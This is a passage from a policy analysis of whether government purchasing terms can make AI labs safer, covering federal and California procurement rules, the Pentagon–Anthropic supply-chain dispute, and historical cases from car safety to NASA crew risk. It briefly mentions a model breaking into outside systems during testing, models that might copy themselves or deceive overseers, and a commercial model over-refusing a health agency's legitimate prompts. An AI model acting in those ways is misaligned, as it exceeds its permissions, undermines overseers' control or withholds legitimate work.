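Tillipman concludes that federal risk frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them." These two did, but we can't tell from examples that lasted how many others did not. AI purchasing policy has been much less durable so far. The Biden administration issued guidance on buying AI in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. Vought's memo will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

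Slowness is also a problem. FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute, and CMMC took about 15 to go from the first order to contracts. The "unbiased AI" policy went from an order to a contract clause in less than ten months, so drafting can be fast when a president cares about the issue. CMMC was slow partly because contractors fought over its terms, and labs would probably fight over the terms of an expensive safety requirement too.

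### Whether any model changed

If purchasing terms can change how labs build models, the bias policy should have produced some sign of it by now, but the public evidence is mostly about weak enforcement. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint to the budget office about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, said that using Grok violated the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust-denial talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform used by more than three million people.

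Hickok was a party to this dispute and wrote in March 2026, before the Energy clause existed. xAI's contract also predated Vought's memo. The episode suggests the administration was reluctant to enforce its own principles against an existing supplier, but it does not show how labs respond to a binding clause.

Neither Hickok nor Tillipman names a lab that changed a model because of the policy. That is weak evidence that none did, because neither set out to find one, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish the summaries of bias tests that contractors give the government on request.

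A lab could also comply without retraining its model, by giving the government's version standing instructions to stay neutral and leaving the public version unchanged. So even if every federal chatbot became neutral, we would not know whether the policy had changed how labs train their models.

### Terms that would cover safety

In a letter to Trump in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group behind the ARI blueprint, proposed that labs get federal contracts only after completing a government evaluation before release and "receiving a greenlight". The letter suggests reviewing developers that spent at least $100m on computing power for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500m a year from AI. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and might later extend to risks such as models copying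 themselves or deceiving their overseers.

A lab that failed would lose only its federal sales and could still release its model to the public. The group proposed the contract condition as a step the administration could take immediately, and also asked for a law with civil penalties. The binding standards in ARI's August blueprint would expire after nine years and let states set stricter rules.

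The difficult part of the May proposal is approving models for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, had reported more than 40 assessments by then. But assessing a model is different from deciding that it is safe enough to release, and somebody would have to set the standard for that decision. To guard against political misuse, the letter suggests that reviewers from an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a lab should recuse themselves.

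The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* proposes a weaker version from the conservative side, which would require companies to take part in continuing safety tests and reporting to get federal contracts. A lab could do badly on the tests and still win a contract. But this requirement would be much easier to introduce, because officials could start before agreeing on a pass mark and would learn from the results.

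*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that government contracts require independent audits, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that government buyers require labs to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would then have a financial reason to judge the lab carefully, which might partly make up for the buyer's lack of expertise.

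The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards. The order lists safeguards against harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control over AI systems.

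The certifications are optional for the state too, because the March order provides only that they "may be incorporated" into contracting. According to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, mentions the March order but doesn't report any certifications.

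By November the state was considering binding rules as well as purchasing terms. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order a model shut down in an emergency.

Another part of the March order could limit federal leverage. If the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk and California's chief information security officer finds the label improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. A lab that loses federal business over its policies might then keep California as a large customer.

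The EU's model terms cover safety in much more detail. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are templates for public bodies buying systems that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The supplier must identify risks before delivery and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance. If the buyer asks, this testing must take place in the buyer's environment. The system must keep logs and allow a person to stop it safely. A supplier with reason to think the system no longer meets the terms must correct it immediately.

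These terms are weaker because the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and checks that its own system conforms to the contract. The clauses also leave the required accuracy levels and cybersecurity measures to annexes. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on these subjects "an empty shell" because one annex is blank and the other almost blank. A town council buying its first AI system would have to work out the hardest numbers, such as the required accuracy levels, for itself.

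IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* confirms that no public body has to use the clauses, and the Commission's disclaimer describes them as a working document, not an official position. A supplier that signs them is bound by them like any other contract terms, and the AI Act's duties apply separately. The clauses are designed for a particular system with a particular purpose, so they would suit a tool that screens benefit claims but would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help plan a cyberattack.

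### What a federal contract is worth to a lab

Direct federal sales seem to be a small part of the largest labs' income. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200m. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20bn at the end of that year, so the full $200m, spent in a single year, would have been about 1% of its revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400bn in 2025, it would have been 0.05%.

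These figures are only a rough guide to the situation in December 2026. OpenAI's revenue has probably grown, which would shrink the share, but newer or classified contracts could raise it. A ceiling is also the most the government can spend, and actual spending may be much lower.

Civilian agencies pay almost nothing for AI labs' models. Hickok reports that OpenAI had a $1 contract running to August 2026 and that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. Labs presumably accept these prices because they hope for larger sales later and want officials to get used to their products. Because the fees are so small, an agency that threatened to cancel would put pressure on a lab mainly by endangering those later sales.

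Suppose a $200m contract yields $80m in profit, and meeting its safety terms raises a lab's chance of winning it by 25 percentage points. By the previous section's method, the lab should spend up to $20m on complying, which would pay for a lot of testing and several audits. But if complying delayed a new model and cost a lab of OpenAI's size 1% of a year's sales, the lab would lose $80m in profit at the same margin. Safety terms in a contract of this size could plausibly get a lab to test and document its models, but are unlikely to get it to hold back a flagship product for long.

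The indirect effect, through a lab's private customers, may be larger. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, at least 100 customers asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to an Anthropic lawyer quoted in Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). The lawyer was asking a court for relief and had reason to stress the damage. The label was also far harsher than losing a bid, because it required companies to stop using Anthropic's models in work directly tied to the Pentagon. Still, the customers' response suggests that private customers, who account for most of a lab's revenue, pay attention to how the government treats the lab.

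Smaller companies are easier to influence. A firm that gets half its income from federal work can't afford to reject a contract clause, and it may choose its AI supplier partly on whether the supplier will help it comply. If enough such firms rent models from the same lab, the lab has a commercial reason to meet federal terms even if its own government contracts are small.

### What the terms miss

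Purchasing terms can miss labs that sell only to the public and developers that let anyone download their models. Vought's memo doesn't require agencies to apply the contract terms to models they get under a free open-source licence, although they should check these models before use. The memo also leaves out AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

Existing contracts can run for a while without the new terms. Agencies should amend them "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. xAI's 18-month contract began in September 2025, so it could run unamended until March 2027, only nine months before the memo expires.

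The exemptions also cover some of the most sensitive work. The memo encourages agencies to apply its principles to national security systems but doesn't require them to. The Energy Department's clause excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says the policy is complicated to apply there because of the research involved, and it promises more guidance.

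Where terms do apply, the buyer may not be able to check whether the vendor meets them. Tillipman argues that agency purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test facilities and classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber abilities. Hickok objects that Vought's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, and quotes the government's statement that its AI platform, USAi, has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". People usually report bad outputs to the vendor, which decides whether to act.

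Central testing would save each agency from repeating the work. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support the evaluation needs of USAi, which the government's central purchasing agency runs. Tillipman proposes going further. CAISI would publish common standards, accredited outside firms would do much of the testing, and a confidential annex would cover classified threats. Suppliers could then see the requirements they had to meet and challenge bad decisions.

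Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. A yearly check like the one in the Energy clause would miss most of those changes. The clause's requirement to give notice of major changes is more useful, provided someone in government has the job of retesting the model when a notice arrives.

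The most serious gap for frontier safety is that the Energy clause covers only systems "provided under this Contract". Whether a lab gives other customers the same improvement depends largely on the cost of keeping two versions. Section 508's accessibility requirements spread through the market because making separate accessible products was expensive. Standing instructions for a chatbot cost almost nothing to duplicate, so a lab has little reason to give the public the federal version. But training a model to resist misuse is expensive to do twice, so a lab that did it for the government might well use the result in its main product.

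Other risks arise before a lab has a product to deliver. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or a model could break into outside systems during testing, as Anthropic's did. A contract could address these risks only by setting terms for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a lab's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. CMMC is a partial precedent because it covers contractors' own computer systems, but only those that handle federal information. A lab could reasonably object that a $1 chatbot contract should not give the government a say in how it guards an unreleased model.

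## When the buyer wants fewer safeguards: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its contracts to make a lab remove safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and defence contractors.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

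US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person controlling them.

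In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

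Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

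Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

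### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The California case concerned a 2010 provision that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not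 trust the company.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which may have made the government's case easier. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. Its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

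Those judges upheld the designation on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that they thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law was written for. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, arguing that Congress's own words supported a different reading.

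The courts disagree about why the government acted, but neither would make the Pentagon buy Claude. Judge Lin said the department was free to choose its AI vendor and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It has largely done so. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

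On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic was therefore still shut out of Pentagon procurement under the 2018 law. Judge Lin's ruling, which was still in effect when the appeals court decided, protected it from the wider ban and the contractor boycott.

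### Who decides what the military may do

The government mainly argued that the elected president should command the armed forces, not Amodei, whom nobody elected. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department saying military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve one. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

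Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people, and a model could use those records to profile each person at very little cost. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

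The argument from democracy is strong, but it justifies only part of what the government did. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. But a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not veto a military operation if the military has other suppliers, and Hegseth said it had many. The argument would be stronger against Anthropic if Claude were the only model good enough for the work, or if the company could switch it off during an operation.

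"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch writes much of the policy on weapons and interprets the law on surveillance. In the long term, it seems right for Congress to close any gaps rather than a company, but that doesn't settle what a supplier should do while the gaps remain.

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and published some of the terms. Under those terms, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud and keep its own safety filters. After public criticism, it added a ban on intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal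 memo, Amodei called the arrangement's safety layer "safety theater".

Amodei had a point about OpenAI's weapons term, since it protects only as much as current policy does. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If a revision relaxed the rules on human control, OpenAI's limit would relax too, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. But Anthropic's limit was only a written promise. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Filters that OpenAI runs itself could at least block some requests.

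xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work earlier in February. Google reportedly accepted similar language in April, in an agreement that also required it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If those reports are right, Google gave the government some influence over the model's technical safeguards as well as its permitted uses.

### Writing the demand into other contracts

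A week after the ban, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, published a draft clause that would extend a similar demand to civilian agencies' contracts. Clause 552.239-7001 would require suppliers to license their AI systems to the government for any lawful purpose, and it would override conflicting terms in their standard licences. It would also bar systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. To protect the government's information, suppliers would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and could not train models on government data.

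The ban on refusals is the most worrying part for safety. Labs train their models to refuse to help with things like making a nerve agent. No law requires most of these refusals, so on a literal reading they are discretionary policies. Officials probably wouldn't enforce the clause that way, but a cautious contractor might still ask a lab for a model that refuses less.

Contractors objected that they would be held responsible for labs whose terms they could not change. The Energy Department's clause on bias has the same problem. Contractors also said the GSA draft's requirement to use American AI was hard to apply to products with components from many countries. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April. The clause was still a draft then, and would bind suppliers only if GSA finalised it and put it in their contracts.

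Trump's instructions to the military and intelligence agencies already apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires them to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for national security reasons, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

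The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and says that observers largely saw it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The wording is less clear. It concerns a company's capability to prevent use, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. Lawyers could argue over whether a contractual right to object counts as such a capability, and over how many refusals make a "pattern of conduct", a phrase that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlights for contractors.

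The exceptions are useful to the government because some agencies still want Anthropic's best models. The National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos when the memorandum came out, and the trade publication Breaking Defense noted that a waiver could allow this to continue. In April, the White House held talks with Amodei about Mythos, which Anthropic called productive. Less than two months earlier, Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again.

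### How much the pressure achieved

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted through ordinary purchasing power. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and its main rivals accepted the general standard. Competition can lead bidders to accept safety terms, but it also works when the buyer wants fewer limits, because each lab knows that another will take the contract.

The February threats were much larger than the loss of a contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. Most of the damage would have come from the boycott by contractors and the ban across other agencies. Anthropic still did not give up its last two limits. Judge Lin treated the boycott and the ban as uses of the government's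 power to punish, which the Constitution restricts more tightly than its power to choose suppliers.

The court record also describes worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers, and one partner's switch to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. This is milder than the lawyer's claim that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts. The Pentagon's action frightened private customers, but we don't know how many left, partly because Judge Lin suspended the measures within a month.

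Other labs may have learned more from the episode than Anthropic did. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic is arguing its own case, but the concern is reasonable. A lab that finds its model unreliable for some military task now has a reason to keep quiet, because it could lose the contract if it wrote the weakness into a usage policy. Its silence would leave the Pentagon knowing less about what it was buying.

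### Limits on use and the safety of the model

None of this shows that Claude itself or any rival model became more dangerous. Judge Lin's order describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The dispute was mainly about the usage policy. Removing a ban on surveillance from a contract does not make a model more likely to deceive its users or its files easier to steal.

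The layers overlap. Anthropic wanted to prohibit autonomous warfare partly because it thought the model would make mistakes, and keeping an unreliable system away from lethal decisions is a safety practice in the ordinary sense. Refusals can also come from training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so this buyer was probably right to want fewer refusals.

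Military buyers also want some of what safety researchers want, since a model that ignores instructions is no use to them. NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it orders standard methods for testing AI in national security work within 120 days. But a controllable model will also carry out a harmful order more dependably, so the result depends on the rules that bind the person in control. The privacy group EPIC is sceptical about those rules, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

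This is a problem for proposals like the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would give federal contracts only to labs whose models get a government "greenlight". An administration could use the same approval process to demand tests for weapons risks or to exclude a lab that limits surveillance. Rules requiring reviewers to recuse themselves from disputes would help a little. Congress could do more by writing the required tests into statute, as it did with accessibility in Section 508, and by barring agencies from using those tests to penalise a lab for limits it has openly set.

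## What earlier purchasing programmes did for safety

Governments attached conditions to their purchases long before they bought AI, and some of those programmes are old enough to have results. FedRAMP and CMMC show that a purchasing condition can last for years, but not whether suppliers improved what they sold to other customers or whether harm fell. Programmes for buying cars, buildings, computers and spacecraft provide better evidence. Two of these four aimed to save energy rather than lives, but one of them has the best study of how a government's requirement spreads to private buyers.

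### Safety equipment on government cars

*An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) found that American car makers in the early 1960s spent almost nothing on safety research because they thought buyers wouldn't pay for safer designs. After years of hearings, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which barred the government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices specified by the General Services Administration (GSA). In June 1965 GSA issued 17 standards for the 1967 models it would buy.

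The government bought only a tiny share of the country's new cars. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported one order from the period for 3,177 sedans, when Americans were buying about 9 million new cars a year. Ten such orders would have made up about a third of 1% of annual sales. The government also set a $1,500 price limit for that order, well below what dealers paid for a mid-sized car, which left it with only one bidder.

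Even so, General Motors announced in February 1966 that all its 1967 models, including those sold to the public, would have dual brakes and a steering column that collapsed in a crash. American Motors arranged to buy the column from GM. Ford planned to keep its rigid column, which met GSA's standard because it sat well below the rim of the steering wheel. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* describes GM as "racing to keep a step ahead of the federal regulators", which suggests that sales to the government were not its main concern. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had made car safety a national issue, and later that year Congress passed a safety law covering all new cars.

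The purchasing standards had more influence as a draft of that law's rules. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 1976 that the first national standards were essentially copies of GSA's. For example, *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Passenger Car Steering* (Kahane, 1981) reports that regulators extended GSA's steering requirements to all new cars from January 1968, and that many 1967 models already met them. GSA's list therefore gave regulators ready-made tests and manufacturers some extra time to prepare.

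Using accident records from North Carolina and New York, GAO found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 car models than in older ones, and 25% to 30% fewer in 1969–70 models. Little of this improvement can be credited to purchasing, because the 1966 models came out before GSA's standards applied, and by then about 30 states required front seat belts in new cars. Age also distorts comparisons between old and new models, since the cars without the new equipment are older when they crash. Kahane tried to correct for this. These studies are decent evidence that the equipment worked, but they can't show what would have happened without the government's purchases.

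Once national rules existed, GSA seems to have stopped trying to exceed them. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged GSA to "again undertake" standards stricter than the legal minimum.

### The air bag order

GSA tried something similar in the 1980s, when it ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side air bags. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put at about $1,050 a car. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer air bags to anyone who wanted them. The Defense Department bought another 300, and in 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more for $12m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). The first 5,300 cars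 were about 0.05% of a year's American car sales.

Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which air bags had inflated, in the Tempos and in 539 police cars that NHTSA had also equipped. None of those crashes caused a severe injury, and Roberts knew of no air bag that had failed to inflate when it should have. This was useful evidence that air bags, which many people distrusted, were reliable.

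The fleets were too small to provide evidence of lives saved, as GAO had warned in advance. The Tempos covered about 250 million miles. At the American death rate of the time, roughly 2.4 per 100 million miles, that distance implies about six deaths. Air bags later turned out to reduce drivers' deaths by 11%, so they would have prevented less than one death in a fleet of that size.

Air bags spread mostly because of a mandate. In July 1984, before Ford had delivered any of the cars, the government ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic crash protection, either air bags or seat belts that fastened themselves, between the 1987 and 1990 models. Kahane reports in *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (1996) that the public almost immediately preferred air bags. The rule also favoured them, because a manufacturer that installed an air bag for the driver could keep ordinary belts for the front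 passenger until late 1993.

As the 1990 deadline approached, Chrysler made driver air bags standard on six car lines in 1988 (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). People bought more than a million cars with driver air bags in 1990, and by 1993 most new cars had them. A 1991 law required air bags for both front seats in every new car from the 1998 model year. The GSA order probably helped Ford learn to make air bags in quantity, and Ford later offered them as an option on the Tempo, but it's hard to credit the order with much more than that.

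The 11% figure comes from a strong comparison, because millions of cars had an air bag for the driver but none for the front passenger, and Kahane could compare the two people's chances of survival in the same kind of car. But the study also linked passenger air bags to the deaths of 22 children by July 1996. The government could not have learned of this danger from its own Tempos, which had no passenger air bags, because a buyer's experience with a product shows only the risks of the version it bought.

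### Green buildings in California

LEED is a certification programme for environmentally friendly buildings, run by a private non-profit organisation. A building earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land. In the 2000s, about 30 California cities adopted green standards, usually LEED, for their own new buildings but did not impose them on private developers.

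Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, matched 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a measure of green tastes. Each year a policy had been in force was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, about 30% of the average total of 7.4 between 2001 and 2008. It was also associated with 0.56 more government buildings, so there were nearly four extra private registrations for each extra government one. Private registrations were also about 12% higher in neighbouring cities without a policy.

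The policies probably worked by breaking a deadlock. A developer won't plan a LEED building if no local architect or contractor understands the standard, and an architect won't study for the LEED exam if no client wants it. A city that commits to LEED guarantees some work. Cities with a policy gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than the matched cities, though this result was only weakly significant.

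Simcoe and Toffel also looked for signs of other explanations. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but they didn't. If they had worked by driving down prices, they should have had more effect in small cities, where suppliers face less competition, but the study found no sign of that either.

This is the only one of the four cases with a comparison group of similar buyers who faced no government requirement, so it is the only one that supports a causal claim about purchasing. That claim is probably true but not certain, because cities chose whether to adopt a policy and matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities with their own past as well as with each other, the increase was no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it was still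 significant in the larger group of neighbours. The estimate has also shrunk since an earlier version of the study. *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, NBER's summary of that version, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities.

Government is also an unusually big customer for builders, accounting for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same effect in markets where government's share of spending is small.

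They did not measure whether the extra certificates helped the environment. Clay, Severnini and Sun, in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, studied federal buildings that earned LEED certificates after renovation and found no significant energy savings on average. One reason was that owners could earn their points in other categories. Buildings with high energy scores did save energy, so requiring a minimum energy score would probably have worked better than requiring the certificate.

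### Computers that go to sleep

*Executive Order 12845* (1993), issued by President Clinton in April, calls the US government the largest buyer of computer equipment in the world. From 18 October that year, any PCs, monitors or printers that agencies bought had to meet Energy Star, the Environmental Protection Agency's standard for saving power when equipment is idle (*Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market* sets out the terms).

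The largest buyer can still have a small share of the market. The government had about 1.5 million PCs in 1993. If it replaced them every four years, it would have bought about 375,000 a year, or about 2.5% of the roughly 15 million sold in the United States.

Manufacturers could easily give other customers the same feature, since laptops already had it and a separate government model would have been pointless. *Using government purchasing power to reduce equipment standby power* argues that a highly visible purchasing policy can influence a market far more than the government's share would suggest. That is plausible here, but the manufacturers had started before the order. *Asleep on the job* reports that 18 firms, including Apple and IBM, had joined Energy Star after its launch in June 1992. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the order's effect from Energy Star's.

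The energy savings are uncertain too. GCN's *Green's salad days* (2007) calculates that the government could have saved about $125m a year if staff had turned off their PCs at night and their monitors when not in use, but that is only an estimate of possible savings. According to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*, a later order directed agencies to activate the sleep settings, so some had presumably bought efficient computers and left the feature off.

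### A limit on the risk of losing a crew

NASA set a numerical safety requirement when it hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The contracts allowed at most a 1 in 270 chance that a mission would kill or permanently disable a crew member. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* explains that this limit covered a 210-day flight, with a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry. The space shuttle's risk was 1 in 90 by the end of its life, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*.

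To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 270, NASA would have needed about 800 flights in a row without a loss, but each company had a contract for six. Engineers therefore estimated how likely each part was to fail and combined the estimates. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays and No ISS Contingency* reported in 2018 that, four years into the contracts, the companies and different parts of NASA still interpreted the 1-in-270 limit inconsistently.

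According to GAO, NASA eventually recorded that both companies had met the limit, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Their flights went very differently. In December 2019 a software error stopped Boeing's uncrewed capsule from reaching the station, and the company set aside $410m in case it had to repeat the flight (SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Worries About Commercial Crew Contingency Plans as Boeing Takes Pre-Tax Charge*). Boeing first carried astronauts in June 2024. Thrusters failed and helium leaked on the way, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. The two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. By then SpaceX had launched 11 crews for NASA without losing one.

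Two suppliers met the same requirement on paper, but one was much more reliable in practice. The calculation may have been reasonable for the faults that engineers had thought of, but it did little to predict the ones that occurred. NASA's other precautions seem to have mattered more. It had its own engineers examine the designs, required test flights, paid for a second supplier and accepted long delays. By August 2019 the $8.5bn programme was several years late, and the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that both companies still had safety problems to fix.

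NASA was almost the entire market at first, but SpaceX has since used the same capsule design for private passengers, who benefit from much of the safety work that NASA paid for. We can't tell how much the 1 in 270 limit contributed to safety, because it applied to both suppliers. Comparing the capsules with the shuttle doesn't help much either, since a capsule that can escape from a failing rocket is a different kind of vehicle.

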